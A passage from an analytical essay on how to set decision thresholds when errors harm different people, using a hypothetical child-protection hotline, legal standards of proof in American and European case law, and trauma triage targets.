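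Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues against treating any harm as impossible to outweigh. Enough mutilations are worse than one death, enough cases of a lesser injury are worse than those mutilations, and so on down through broken ankles and sprains to mild headaches. If "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, enough headaches are worse than a death. Anyone who denies this must reject one of the steps or give up that assumption. Defenders of limited aggregation can answer that their principle is about what officials should do and does not rank outcomes. But Norcross also points out that raising a speed limit can be the right decision even though it trades a few deaths for the convenience of many drivers. Child protection agencies make a similar trade when they decline to inspect every home in their area, since doing so would surely find some children in danger.

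Repetition makes the problem worse. *Separateness of Persons* recounts Parfit's example of a rule that gives one person an extra year of life rather than giving any number of others an extra minute each. If a community of just over a million people applied the rule once for each member, everyone would gain a year, whereas choosing the minutes each time would have given everyone about two years. Organisations also apply thresholds repeatedly. Families in a neighbourhood that generates many reports may be investigated again and again, and if the agency dismisses each investigation as too small to count, it will overlook a burden that has become serious. To avoid this, Voorhoeve's test would have to cover everything a policy does to a person over time.

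Voorhoeve restricts the discussion to outcomes that are certain and to public action against naturally occurring harms. A child protection agency faces uncertain outcomes and imposes some of the harm itself.

### Prospects or results?

Under Scanlon's contractualism, a policy is acceptable only if no individual could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Only individuals can object, so the modest objections of 235 parents do not add up to one large objection. When outcomes are uncertain, contractualists disagree about whether to judge a policy ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by what eventually happens to them.

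*On Ex Ante Contractualism* explains that the first approach satisfies the strongest individual claim, measured by what a policy can be expected to do for each person. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends this approach as a way to take account of how many people are affected without aggregating their claims. In the hotline example, a missed case does a harm of 50 and an investigation does a harm of 5, and we assume for simplicity that an investigation averts all of the harm of a missed case. The agency cannot tell the 260 families between A and B apart, so each child has a 25 in 260 chance of being in danger. Threshold B is therefore worth 4.8 to each child (25 ÷ 260 × 50). Each parent has a 235 in 260 chance of going through a needless investigation, an expected loss of 4.5. The child's claim is slightly stronger, so on this approach the agency should choose B.

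This applies the cost formula to one child and one parent at a time, and the answer still changes at a probability of 9.1 percent. Someone who refuses to add losses across families can therefore reach the same threshold as a utilitarian.

The result depends on treating the agency's ignorance as if it were chance. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting a complaint only for objective risk, not for uncertainty that comes only from missing information. In the hotline example, each child already is or is not in danger, and the figure of 25 in 260 reflects only the agency's ignorance. A safe parent in this band is certain to go through a needless investigation under B, and an endangered child is certain to suffer under A. Without the discount, the comparison is 5 against 50, and the child's claim is far stronger. A prediction that a man may assault his partner next year is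 more likely to involve objective risk, because he may not yet have decided what to do.

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) gives the fullest argument for judging a choice by its results. Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them with one of two medicines. She must give both children the same one. On a scale where full sight is worth 1, the first medicine leaves both children at 0.8. The second leaves one child at 1 and the other at 0.65, with equal chances for each. The second has the higher expected value for both children, at 0.825, but Teresa knows it will leave one of them much worse off. If she knew which one, she would choose the first medicine for that child's sake, assuming she gives extra weight to whoever ends up worst off. Since she would make the same choice whichever child it was, she has no reason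 to choose differently when she doesn't know which it is.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply this to a decision by an American task force in 2009. The task force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because, for each woman, the expected harms slightly exceeded the expected benefits. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think public officials should also have given weight to the women who would die early from undiagnosed cancer. They suggest moving resources from other services to make screening less burdensome, even if each woman's overall prospects became slightly worse.

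The argument supports B over A if an agency would prefer B once it knew which 25 children were in danger. The principle ranks only the available options, and visiting only those 25 families is not one of them because the agency does not know who they are. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve deliberately exclude cases in which helping one person means harming another, so their argument does not show that the agency may impose 235 needless investigations.

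The two approaches also differ over what the agency owes people afterwards. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. On their view, a family harmed by a policy that was fair to everyone beforehand has no further complaint. Anyone who thinks the agency owes such a family something has a reason to consider a policy's actual results.

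### When an investigation ends in a child's removal

So far the false positives have been mild. Suppose that one needless investigation in 50 ends with the agency wrongly taking a child away, and that this raises the loss from 5 to 45. A wrongful removal would happen to about five of the 235 families between A and B. The average cost of a false positive rises from 5 to 5.8, so the cost ratio falls from 10 to 8.6, which is below the marginal exchange rate of 9.4.

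| How losses count | All false positives are mild | One in 50 ends in a wrongful removal |
|---|---|---|
| Add up everything (full aggregation) | B (1,250 for the children against 1,175 for the families) | A (1,250 against 1,363) |
| Add up only losses of similar size (limited aggregation) | B (1,250 against 0) | B (1,250 against about 212) |
| Compare individual prospects (ex ante contractualism) | B (4.8 against 4.5) | A (4.8 against 5.2) |
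| Compare the worst individual results (ex post contractualism) | B (50 against 5) | B (50 against 45) |

The agreement in the middle column is sensitive to the loss assigned to a missed case. If that loss were 25 instead of 50, the first and third methods would favour A, while the other two would still favour B.

In the right-hand column, limited aggregation leaves out the 230 families who had only a visit and counts the few who lost a child. It would favour A if about 28 of the 235 families lost a child. Comparing the worst individual results gives the same answer for five removals as for 100, which is a serious weakness in a method for running a large agency. The 50 and the 45 are also close enough that the answer depends on how bad it is for a child to lose safe parents. For some young children, it may be as bad as the harm the agency feared.

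All four methods therefore give an agency a reason to set a separate, much higher threshold for removal. If that prevents most wrongful removals, the choice between A and B depends again on the middle column. An agency that lets a high score lead almost automatically from a visit to a removal cannot defend its threshold by saying that a visit is a minor burden.

### Is it worse to intervene wrongly than to miss a case?

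None of these calculations distinguishes harm that the agency does from harm that it allows. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve mention the distinction in their mammogram case, where testing a woman may harm her, while not testing her only makes it less likely that doctors can help. Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing the same harm. In the simplest comparison, B is ahead by 1,250 to 1,175, so anyone who thinks that inflicted losses are more than about 6 percent worse than allowed ones should choose A.

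Nozick's side constraints would forbid the agency from violating rights, not just give violations extra weight. In his theory, people have rights against certain treatment but no natural right to help. If an agency fails to notice abuse, only the parent has violated the child's rights. The agency therefore could not justify violating a safe family's rights by pointing to the number of children it would save.

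Side constraints are difficult to apply when nobody knows the facts. If investigating a safe family always violated its rights, the agency could act only when it was certain, and it would miss almost all of the 100 endangered children. If the family has a right only against investigation without sufficient grounds, somebody must set another threshold for what is sufficient. Courts face the same problem when they decide how much suspicion justifies an intrusion. Rights are more useful as limits on particular actions. For example, a rule that no agency may remove a child on the strength of a score alone protects every family, however many children a looser rule might save.

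Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule challenged the distinction between doing and allowing in a 2005 article on capital punishment. They argued that if executions deter murders, a government that refuses to execute murderers is responsible for the murders that executions would have prevented. A government, unlike a private person, is always choosing between policies, and leaving people exposed to violence is one of its choices. Carol Steiker replied in the same law journal that even if governments have special duties to protect people, not every failure to protect is as bad as a killing. She argued that an execution is a purposeful killing and, if unjustified, also a distinctive kind of injustice. John Donohue and Justin Wolfers separately disputed the evidence that executions deter murder.

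Sunstein and Vermeule's argument about responsibility is stronger for thresholds than for executions. The same officials determine both errors by choosing one number, and raising the threshold from B to A is as much an act as lowering it from A to B. The agency has also invited the public to report its worries, and a neighbour who has called the hotline may reasonably do nothing more. Steiker's point about purpose has less force here, because nobody wants a safe family to suffer and the agency would leave the family alone if it knew they were safe.

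But being responsible for both errors does not make them equally bad. The agency controls what its own staff do to a family, while an abusive parent chooses to hurt a child and bears most of the blame for it. That seems to justify giving inflicted harm some extra weight when the action is severe, such as an arrest or a removal, and very little when it is a phone call. The formula already includes the probability and the effectiveness of the action, so it accounts for the fact that an investigation's burden is certain while its benefit is speculative. People sometimes use this difference to defend a larger extra weight, but that would count it twice.

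In medical triage the distinction makes little difference. A nurse who gives the last bed to one patient does not attack the patient who goes without. Over-triage and under-triage both result in somebody not being helped in time.

### Innocent suspects and defenceless victims

Another argument for a higher threshold is that a wrongly suspected person has done nothing to lose the protection that everyone else enjoys. A violent man may have no complaint if the police restrain him to protect his partner, but a harmless man who merely resembles him on paper has given nobody a reason to restrain him.

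This is a good argument against the claim that a suspect's interests matter less, but it doesn't settle the choice between A and B, because the children A misses are innocent too. The agency also doesn't use the safe families in the sense that troubled Nozick. It would find the same 25 children if the other 235 families did not exist, and those families' suffering is a side effect of the agency not knowing which families are safe.

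Reason's *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, a discussion of Nozick's book, explains that his chapter on risk is about how one may respond to people whose actions impose significant risks but do not themselves violate anyone's rights. The chapter's title, "Prohibition, Compensation and Risk", suggests that society may sometimes restrict such people but should compensate them for what they lose. This answer suits false positives well, and a safe parent has an even stronger case for compensation because the parent never posed the risk. Compensation would also put part of the cost of a low threshold into the agency's budget, where the officials who choose the threshold would notice it.

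The third asymmetry favours a lower threshold. A baby cannot phone for help, leave the house or appeal against a decision not to investigate, whereas a parent under suspicion can answer questions, find a lawyer and complain. An agency can close a needless investigation within weeks, but it cannot reverse a death. These are sound reasons for giving extra weight to the harm done to a missed child, provided that an investigation would protect the child.

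However, they apply unevenly. A parent who is poor or afraid of losing a child may have little practical power to object. A child whom an agency wrongly removes is as defenceless as one it wrongly leaves at home. In an emergency department, both the patient who waits too long and the patient who gets priority by mistake may be too ill to argue. An adult victim of domestic violence may be in great danger and still know things about her partner that no risk score includes. If officials lower the threshold because they assume she is helpless, they may impose measures she has good reason to refuse, such as an arrest she expects to provoke him.

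## How does the law divide the risk of error between the parties?

A standard of proof is a decision threshold expressed in words. It sets how confident a judge or jury must be in a disputed fact before acting on it. American law has three main standards. In most civil cases, the plaintiff must prove the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts often require an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", when the state wants to do something drastic to a person in a non-criminal case.

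Judges rarely explain why the standards differ, but one did in the U.S. Supreme Court case *In re Winship* (1970). A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook, and sent him to a training school where he could be held for six years. The judge conceded that the proof might not meet the criminal standard, but a state statute required only a preponderance of the evidence. New York's highest court accepted the lower standard, partly because such proceedings were meant "to save the child". The Supreme Court reversed, holding that good intentions do not justify weaker proof when a child may lose his liberty.

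Justice John Harlan agreed, reasoning that nobody can be certain about a past event, so some findings will be wrong. A lower standard of proof frees fewer guilty people but convicts more innocent ones. He thought the choice of standard should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two errors. Harlan considered a mistake in an ordinary lawsuit equally serious whichever side it hurt, but thought it far worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one.

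Legal standards of proof reflect the relative harm of each error, as the threshold formula does, but without numbers. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent, as in an ordinary lawsuit. If a wrongful conviction (a false positive) is ten times as harmful as a wrongful acquittal (a false negative), the ratio of false-negative harm to false-positive harm is 0.1, and the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 91 percent.

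Courts have mostly refused to name such figures. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), a federal judge in New York published his colleagues' estimates for reasonable doubt, which ranged from 76 to 95 percent. A judge who requires 76 percent treats a wrongful conviction as about three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and one who requires 95 percent treats it as 19 times as bad. A later survey of American trial judges, *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, found answers on reasonable doubt very close to those judges gave around 1970, so the average may be stable even though individuals disagree. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) point out that jurors and lawyers also understand the phrase so differently that one defendant may be convicted and another acquitted on nearly identical facts. A numerical threshold would at least treat those two defendants alike.

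### Why Blackstone's ratio is not a cost ratio

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". His ratio compares how many errors of each kind occur, whereas the formula for the conviction threshold depends on how bad each error is. Many writers have inferred from Blackstone's ratio that jurors should convict only if they think the probability of guilt is at least 91 percent. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) shows that this inference is wrong. A threshold of 91 percent can produce any ratio of errors, depending on how well juries tell guilty people from innocent ones and on what share of defendants are guilty.

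Suppose a court tries 1,000 defendants and convicts those whose probability of guilt is at least 91 percent. The evidence puts that probability at 95 percent for 900 of them and at 10 percent for the other 100. The court convicts the 900, of whom 45 are innocent, and acquits the 100, of whom 10 are guilty. It convicts 4.5 innocent people for each guilty person it acquits, even though every juror followed the 91 percent rule.

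The same confusion can arise with the 1,000 hotline reports. Threshold B produces 415 needless investigations and 15 missed children, or about 28 needless investigations for each missed child. B is better than A for anyone who thinks a missed child is more than 9.4 times as bad as a needless investigation, because moving from A to B adds 9.4 needless investigations for each additional child reached. Defending B doesn't require thinking a missed child is 28 times as bad, since the ratio of errors leaves out the 85 children B reaches.

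The agency could also meet a target for the ratio by making more errors. If it promised no more than 20 needless investigations for each missed child, it could keep the promise at B by missing six more children. DeKay concludes that the problem is the wish for a particular ratio of errors, not the use of probability thresholds. He also defends Harlan, whom some scholars had read as wanting wrongful acquittals to outnumber wrongful convictions. Harlan claimed only that the standard affects how often each error occurs, and that the choice of standard should depend on how bad each error is.

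Laudan (2008), in *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice*, rejects Blackstone's ratio for a different reason. He would compare an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted of a serious crime with their risk of becoming the victim of someone a court falsely acquitted. This counts the people harmed by wrongful acquittals, whom Blackstone's ratio leaves out. The comparison is easiest to accept when everyone runs both risks to a similar degree, but in child protection the parent runs the risk of a false finding, while the risk from a wrongly dismissed case falls mostly on the child.

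### Sharing the risk with the state

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court turned Harlan's reasoning into a rule about who bears the risk of error. Frank Addington's mother had asked a court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely after police arrested him for threatening to assault her. He admitted that he was mentally ill but denied that he was dangerous. The Court explained that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the litigants. Parties to a dispute over money share it roughly equally, while in a criminal trial society bears almost all of it. The Court reasoned that a person facing indefinite confinement should not have to share the risk equally with the state, because a mistake would hurt that person much more, so it required more than a preponderance of the evidence.

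But the Court declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Doctors and relatives would have later chances to notice a wrongful commitment, and a wrongful release could also harm the patient by leaving a serious illness untreated. The Court also doubted that psychiatrists could ever prove dangerousness to the criminal standard. This last reason matters for any decision that depends on predicting violence, because setting a threshold that almost no prediction can reach amounts to deciding not to act, regardless of the harm to the people left at risk.

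The opinion is weak for cases with three parties because it treats the danger to other people as an interest of the state, so the mother whom Addington had threatened has no separate place in the comparison. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, also objects to arguments from high stakes because multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same factor does not change which side outweighs the other. A serious threat to one party's liberty supports a higher threshold only if the opposite error is less serious.

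The Court still treats equal sharing of the risk of error as the normal rule in civil cases. In *E.M.D. Sales v. Carrera* (2025), it held that employers need only a preponderance of the evidence to prove that workers are exempt from overtime pay, although the workers argued that the public interest in fair pay called for a higher standard.

### Ending a parent's rights

*Santosky v. Kramer* (1982) is the closest that American constitutional law has come to setting a threshold in child protection. New York officials had removed three children from John and Annie Santosky. A judge found by a preponderance of the evidence that the parents had permanently neglected the children, and ended their parental rights, which would free the children for adoption. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Constitution requires at least clear and convincing evidence to end parental rights.

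Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, weighed the private interests at stake, the risk of error, and the government's interest in keeping its procedure. The parents could permanently lose their children, including any right to visit them. The government's interest in the lower standard was slight, since 35 states already used a higher one without apparent effect on speed or cost. New York already required clear and convincing evidence for traffic offences.

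On the risk of error, Blackmun argued that the hearing favoured the state. The law's definition of neglect was vague, and the parents were often poor or from minority groups, which left room for bias. The agency's caseworkers gathered the evidence and testified. Because the agency already had the children, it could influence how often parents saw them and then cite the lack of contact. If it lost, it could try again. These points are partly about calibration, because when the evidence reaching a judge favours the agency, a judge who feels 55 percent sure may be right less than half the time. A higher standard compensates for that overconfidence.

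Blackmun's central argument rests on the consequences of each error. A wrongful termination needlessly destroys a family, while a wrongful refusal to terminate usually preserves what he called "an uneasy status quo", because the child is already in foster care and a judge can keep the child there. He added that termination doesn't guarantee adoption, so a child may lose its parents without gaining new ones. Until the state proves the parents unfit, he argued, parent and child share an interest in avoiding a wrongful termination.

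Justice William Rehnquist replied for the dissenters that the opposite mistake also harms the child. If a court wrongly preserves unfit parents' rights, the child either goes back to an abusive home or stays in foster care. He cited a study of New York in which more than half of the children in foster care had been there for over two years, and more than 30 percent for over five. The oldest Santosky child had come into care with a broken thigh bone in a home-made splint, and an attempt to return her had failed. Rehnquist concluded that neither side's interests clearly outweighed the other's, so New York's legislature could divide the risk equally. He also thought the majority ignored the rest of the procedure, which gave the parents free lawyers, repeated hearings and more than four years of help.

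Rehnquist was right that both kinds of error harm the child, which the majority obscured by describing the hearing as a contest between the state and the parents. But Blackmun was more persuasive that wrongful termination is the worse error, as long as foster care keeps the child safe. Most of the judges in *Fatico* put clear and convincing evidence somewhere between 60 and 75 percent. A standard in that range treats a wrongful termination as one and a half to three times as bad as a wrongful refusal to terminate, which is a modest difference for a loss that nobody can reverse. The case for even that difference weakens the longer children wait in poor placements.

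Blackmun's comparison would support a far lower threshold at the hotline, even though the same parents and children are involved. A child whom the agency wrongly screens out is at home with nobody watching, while a family it wrongly investigates usually stays together.

The majority also required the standard to be fixed in advance for a whole class of proceedings, because litigants and judges must know at the outset how the law will divide the risk of error. It left states free to set a higher standard. Congress had already required proof beyond a reasonable doubt before a court could end the rights of Native American parents.

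### Standards that change what people do

Kaplow argues that the standard of proof also affects which cases arise, because people adjust their behaviour to the chance of a penalty. The analysis above takes those cases as given. A lower standard deters more people from harmful acts but also discourages harmless ones, as when doctors avoid risky patients for fear of lawsuits. In his view, the best standard depends on the size of these effects, which a court cannot infer from the probability that a particular defendant is guilty.

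A stricter standard can therefore harm more innocent people. Suppose police investigate 100 burglaries a year and 5 percent of the investigations end with a penalty for an innocent person. A stricter standard cuts that share to 4 percent, but it also deters fewer burglars, and police now investigate 150 burglaries a year. The number of innocent people penalized rises from five to six. Kaplow presents this as plausible and says that the evidence needed to set standards well is hard to obtain.

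He treats decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a driver or approve a drug, separately. In these cases the decision-maker can mostly compare the benefits and harms of each outcome, as a doctor does, so the cost formula fits well. A hotline decision is mainly of this kind, since its purpose is to protect a child from future harm. But it may also change how parents behave. If parents expect an investigation after any suspicious injury, some may be more careful with a child and others may avoid the doctor. Counting errors only among the reports received would miss both groups.

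### A duty to protect and a duty to leave alone

European human rights law addresses both errors. *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil and killed the boy's father. The European Court of Human Rights held that when the authorities know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from someone else's crimes, they must do what is reasonable within their powers to prevent it. The court accepted that police cannot prevent every crime and must respect suspects' rights, and it found no violation of the right to life.

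The European Court of Human Rights found a violation in *Opuz v. Turkey* (2009). Turkish authorities had repeatedly dropped cases against a violent man after his wife and mother-in-law withdrew their complaints, and he later shot his mother-in-law dead. The court said that a perpetrator's rights cannot override a victim's right to life and to physical and mental integrity, so respect for family privacy did not excuse the failure to protect the women.

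In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights made risk assessment part of the duty. Police had barred a violent father from the family home, but he went to his son's school, shot the boy and then killed himself. The court held that authorities must respond to domestic violence at once and assess the danger thoroughly and on their own initiative, without relying only on what the victim tells them. Any measures must be adequate and proportionate to the risk they find. The court decided by ten votes to seven that Austria had met this standard, because officials could not have recognised a real and immediate risk to the boy's life at the time.

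The boy's mother argued that the authorities should have detained the father, which would have required strong grounds. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Kurt v Austria* argues that the risk assessment should have covered the children, since the father had threatened to kill them, and that officials should have warned the school. A warning restricts a suspect far less than detention does, so a much lower probability of violence would have justified a warning.

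The right to respect for private and family life limits intervention. In the European Court of Human Rights case *Strand Lobben and Others v. Norway* (2019), Norwegian authorities had taken a baby into foster care, ended his mother's parental authority and let the foster parents adopt him. The court ruled by 13 votes to four that Norway had violated the rights of both mother and son. It objected mainly to how the authorities had reached the decision, in particular to the lack of up-to-date expert evidence on the mother's abilities and the boy's needs.

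An earlier panel of the court had approved the adoption by four votes to three. The three dissenters had accepted foster care but not adoption, largely because adoption is irreversible (Strasbourg Observers, 2019). A separate article on the same academic blog criticises the final judgment for reviewing the procedure and avoiding the substance. The criticism is fair, since a government agency can learn from the case that old evidence is not enough, but not how likely harm must be before it may end a family tie.

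American constitutional law restrains the error of removing a child too soon, but generally not the error of leaving a child in danger. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), Wisconsin officials had received repeated reports that a father was abusing his young son but left the boy at home. The father eventually beat him so severely that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that due process limits what the state does to people and does not generally oblige it to protect them from private violence. Rehnquist, by then Chief Justice, observed that the officials might have faced a due process claim if they had removed the boy too soon.

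States can create a duty to protect children in their own laws, but under the federal due process guarantee alone, an agency that wants to avoid liability is usually safer raising its threshold. Raising the threshold does not protect European authorities in the same way, because they may violate one person's rights by doing too little and another's by doing too much. No court in either system has stated the probability at which an agency should investigate a family.

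### Little evidence to investigate, much to remove

Most legal systems ask for more proof as an intervention becomes more severe. New York's rules after *Santosky* illustrate the pattern.

| Step | What the law asks for | What the family faces |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation after a hotline report | An allegation that could amount to abuse or neglect | Visits, questions and an official record |
| Emergency removal | Imminent danger to the child's life or health | Separation, with a court hearing to follow |
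| Court finding of abuse or neglect | Preponderance of the evidence | Supervision or a longer removal |
| End of parental rights | Clear and convincing evidence | Permanent loss of the legal relationship |
| Criminal conviction of a parent | Proof beyond a reasonable doubt | Punishment and a criminal record |

It makes sense for later steps to require more proof, because officials often need an investigation to obtain that proof. This order also allows a low threshold for the first step without accepting many wrongful removals. If there is a 10 percent chance that a child is in danger and a later step requires 75 percent, the odds of danger have to rise from 1:9 to 3:1. The investigators therefore need evidence that is 27 times as likely to turn up in a family with an endangered child as in a safe one.

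This gives an agency some support for using a risk score at the hotline, where even a well-calibrated estimate of 10 percent may be enough reason to investigate. But a rule that permits an investigation on weak evidence does not require one or settle which of the permitted cases deserve a visit. A score is also not the same as legal grounds, because it estimates what will happen from the records of many families, while a judge in a neglect case decides whether particular parents did particular things. A family can have a high score because of poverty or past contact with the agency, even when the new allegation describes nothing unlawful.

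The protection at the later steps also depends on officials not counting the score twice. Suppose a high score raises the chance of danger from 10 to 40 percent, and an investigation then finds nothing that points either way, so the chance is still 40 percent. If a caseworker then counts the score again as new evidence, the estimate rises to 80 percent, which is above the 75 percent needed for the later step. An agency can prevent this by keeping the score out of the file that goes to court, although a caseworker who has seen it may still interpret something like an untidy kitchen differently.

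Even a standard of proof that worked perfectly would not protect most of the 415 safe families the agency investigates at threshold B, because their cases usually close before any judge applies it. The hotline threshold is therefore their main protection.

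## Who is harmed by over-triage and under-triage in medicine?

Judges have mostly declined to say how many errors of each kind they would accept, but American trauma surgeons publish figures for both. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and where they should get it. After an accident, an ambulance crew chooses a hospital, the hospital decides whether to call out its full trauma team, and a nurse may decide who sees a doctor first. They work quickly from a few signs, such as blood pressure or the position of a wound, so they sometimes rate a patient's needs too low (under-triage) or too high (over-triage).

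Under-triage harms the patient whose condition staff underestimate. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which in-hospital deaths were 20 percent lower among seriously injured adults in Level I trauma centres, the best-equipped kind, than among similar patients in hospitals that were not trauma centres.

Over-triage does the patient little medical harm, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014), a manual of standards for trauma centres. Over-triage can seriously harm other patients, but only when the centre is short of beds or staff.

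When appointments are scarce, over-triage can harm other patients as well as the one being triaged. Dominitz and Manski mention American advice on how soon to repeat a colonoscopy after a doctor finds polyps. Patients at higher risk of cancer should return soon, while patients at lower risk should be spared the harms of unnecessary examinations. If the clinic has free appointments, calling a patient back too early or too late harms only that patient. When it is full, an unnecessary examination also delays someone else's.

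The same change can happen when a chatbot advises people whether to seek care. Sending one worried user to hospital takes up that person's evening. Giving the same cautious advice to thousands of users could fill the waiting rooms and lengthen the wait for everyone there, including people who never used the chatbot.

### The trauma surgeons' targets

The College's 2014 manual set a goal of less than 5 percent under-triage. Newgard and colleagues give the targets for American trauma systems as at most 5 percent under-triage and at most 35 percent over-triage. Both documents justify the imbalance on the grounds that under-triage can cause avoidable deaths, while over-triage mainly wastes money and effort. This explains why the limit for over-triage should be higher than the limit for under-triage, but not why the limits should be set at 35 and 5 percent.

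The College's current rules put less weight on the numbers. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires every trauma centre to review its over- and under-triage rates but gives no figure for either, so a hospital must examine its errors but need not keep them below a limit. Asked whether older requirements, such as those on under-triage, still apply, the College replies in its *2022 Standards Q&A* that the 2022 edition stands alone and that both errors should prompt a review. A further edition of *Resources* came out in October 2026 and takes effect in October 2027.

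The targets are also ambiguous, because the two documents measure the errors differently. Newgard and colleagues define under-triage as the percentage of seriously injured patients whom crews take to ordinary hospitals, and over-triage as the percentage of patients with lesser injuries whom they take to trauma centres. These are one minus sensitivity and one minus specificity. To judge when hospitals call out their trauma teams, the 2014 manual instead defines under-triage as the percentage of patients without a full call-out who had major injuries, and over-triage as the percentage of full call-outs that were for patients without major injuries.

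Suppose 100 of 1,000 injured people are seriously hurt, and an ambulance service reports 5 percent under-triage and 35 percent over-triage. The meaning of those figures depends on how under-triage and over-triage are defined.

| | Newgard and colleagues' definitions | The 2014 manual's method |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously injured people who reach a trauma centre | 95 | 54 |
| Seriously injured people who do not | 5 | 46 |
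| People with lesser injuries who go to a trauma centre | 315 | 29 |

By the second method, a service could meet both targets and still miss almost half of the seriously injured. The College intended that method for patients who have already reached a trauma centre, where serious injuries are more common, so the two methods' results would usually differ less in practice. Anyone who compares two hospitals' rates, or holds a triage model to "the 5 percent standard", still needs to know which method was used.

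Which patients count as triage errors also depends on how serious injury is defined. Newgard and colleagues accept several definitions from the research literature, including a score of at least 16 on a scale of anatomical damage, the need for certain operations or large transfusions, and death in hospital. If triage flags a patient who scores below 16 but needs an emergency operation, that patient is a false positive under the first definition and a true positive under the second.

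### How a panel moved the threshold

Ambulance crews check a list of signs rather than calculating a probability. Any one sign is enough to recommend a trauma centre, so adding a sign to the list lowers the threshold. According to an article from the American Association for the Surgery of Trauma (AAST), the criteria for calling out a trauma team are designed to include patients who turn out not to need one, because no list of manageable length could identify exactly the patients who do.

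In 2021, the ambulance list was revised by an expert panel that included ambulance clinicians, emergency doctors, surgeons, nurses, administrators, researchers and representatives of interested organisations. The published description of its membership does not mention patients. The panel also drew on survey responses from 3,958 ambulance clinicians. It took the 5 and 35 percent targets as given and decided which signs the list should include.

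Some of the guideline's changes moved the threshold. For example, under the 2011 list, an adult had to fall more than 20 feet for the height alone to count, and the new list reduced this to 10 feet. This criterion belongs to a moderate-risk group with its own advice on where to take the patient, so the guideline has two levels of response.

The test that a new sign had to pass also changed, though less visibly. In 2011, at least 20 percent of the patients with the sign had to be seriously injured. This minimum positive predictive value allowed up to four needless trips for each seriously injured patient the sign identified. In 2021 the panel replaced this test with measures that do not depend on the base rate, such as the likelihood ratio. A sign could now pass with a ratio of 2, meaning that it was twice as common among seriously injured patients as among other patients.

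One of the new signs is a heart rate higher than the upper blood pressure reading. In studies of patients outside hospital, this sign had a sensitivity of 37 percent and a specificity of 85 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 37 ÷ 15, or about 2.5. If 10 percent of injured people are seriously hurt, then out of every 1,000 injured people the sign picks out 37 who are seriously hurt and 135 who are not, or fewer than four needless trips for each useful one. If only 2 percent are seriously hurt, there are about 20 needless trips for each useful one. The sign would have passed the 2011 test at 10 percent but failed it at 2 percent, while it passes the 2021 test at both.

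Newgard and colleagues made the change because predictive values from different studies are hard to compare. That is a good reason when the goal is to measure how informative a sign is. But the number of other patients who may have to wait depends on the base rate, which the new test doesn't include.

### When trauma centres are full

A review that Newgard and colleagues cite found under-triage of 14 to 34 percent and over-triage of 12 to 31 percent. All the systems in that review sent fewer lightly injured people to trauma centres than the policy allows, but they missed far more seriously injured people than the 5 percent target. The signs used for triage may not be good enough to reach that target, but those systems still had room to lower the threshold before exceeding the over-triage limit.

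Limited capacity may be one reason major trauma patients are under-triaged. *Undertriage of major trauma patients in the US emergency departments* (2014) found that more than a third of these patients were under-triaged. Level I and II centres would have needed 51.5 percent more capacity to take them all, which the paper described as infeasible. The American College of Surgeons reported in August 2025 that a third of severely injured patients still go first to a Level III centre or a hospital that is not a trauma centre, and that fewer than half of those move on to a Level I centre.

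If all the missing patients had arrived at centres with no spare capacity, about a third of the patients who needed a place would have gone without one. Lowering the threshold would then have changed who missed out, without reducing the number. The College's view that over-triage does little harm holds for a centre with empty beds, but the shortage described in the 2014 study suggests that many centres would not have enough beds if crews followed the target.

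About half of seriously injured older Americans are treated outside trauma centres, but it is unclear how much this harms them. Newgard and colleagues report that some studies found lower mortality for older patients in major centres and others found no difference. If trauma centres prevent less harm in older patients, the cost formula gives a higher threshold for sending them there. The guideline nevertheless recommends trauma centres for them until the evidence is clearer. That is a reasonable precaution when trauma centres have room, but when beds are short, it may give a bed to a patient who gains little from it instead of one who would gain a lot.

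### When over-triage can kill

The ambulance guideline does not apply to mass-casualty events such as bombings. In its 2014 manual, the College reverses its usual priority for these events. It warns that over-triage can reduce survival in them and that staff should keep it to a minimum.

Much of the case for this warning comes from the work of Eric Frykberg, an American surgeon. *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut* (Frykberg and Tepas, 1988) combined published reports of 220 bombings with 3,357 casualties, of whom 2,934 survived the explosion itself. A later review, *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings* (Frykberg, 2002), reported that the more over-triage there was after a bombing, the larger the share of critically injured survivors who died.

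Suppose a hospital receives 40 survivors, four of them in critical condition, and has one surgical team that spends 20 minutes on each patient. Under a cautious rule, staff rate 16 people as critical, including all four who really are, and the team sees those 16 in random order. Under a strict rule, staff rate only six as critical, including three of the four. The fourth critical patient waits with everyone else until the team has seen those six.

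| | Cautious rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for critical patients whom staff recognise | 150 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Average wait for the critical patient whom staff miss | None missed | 450 minutes |
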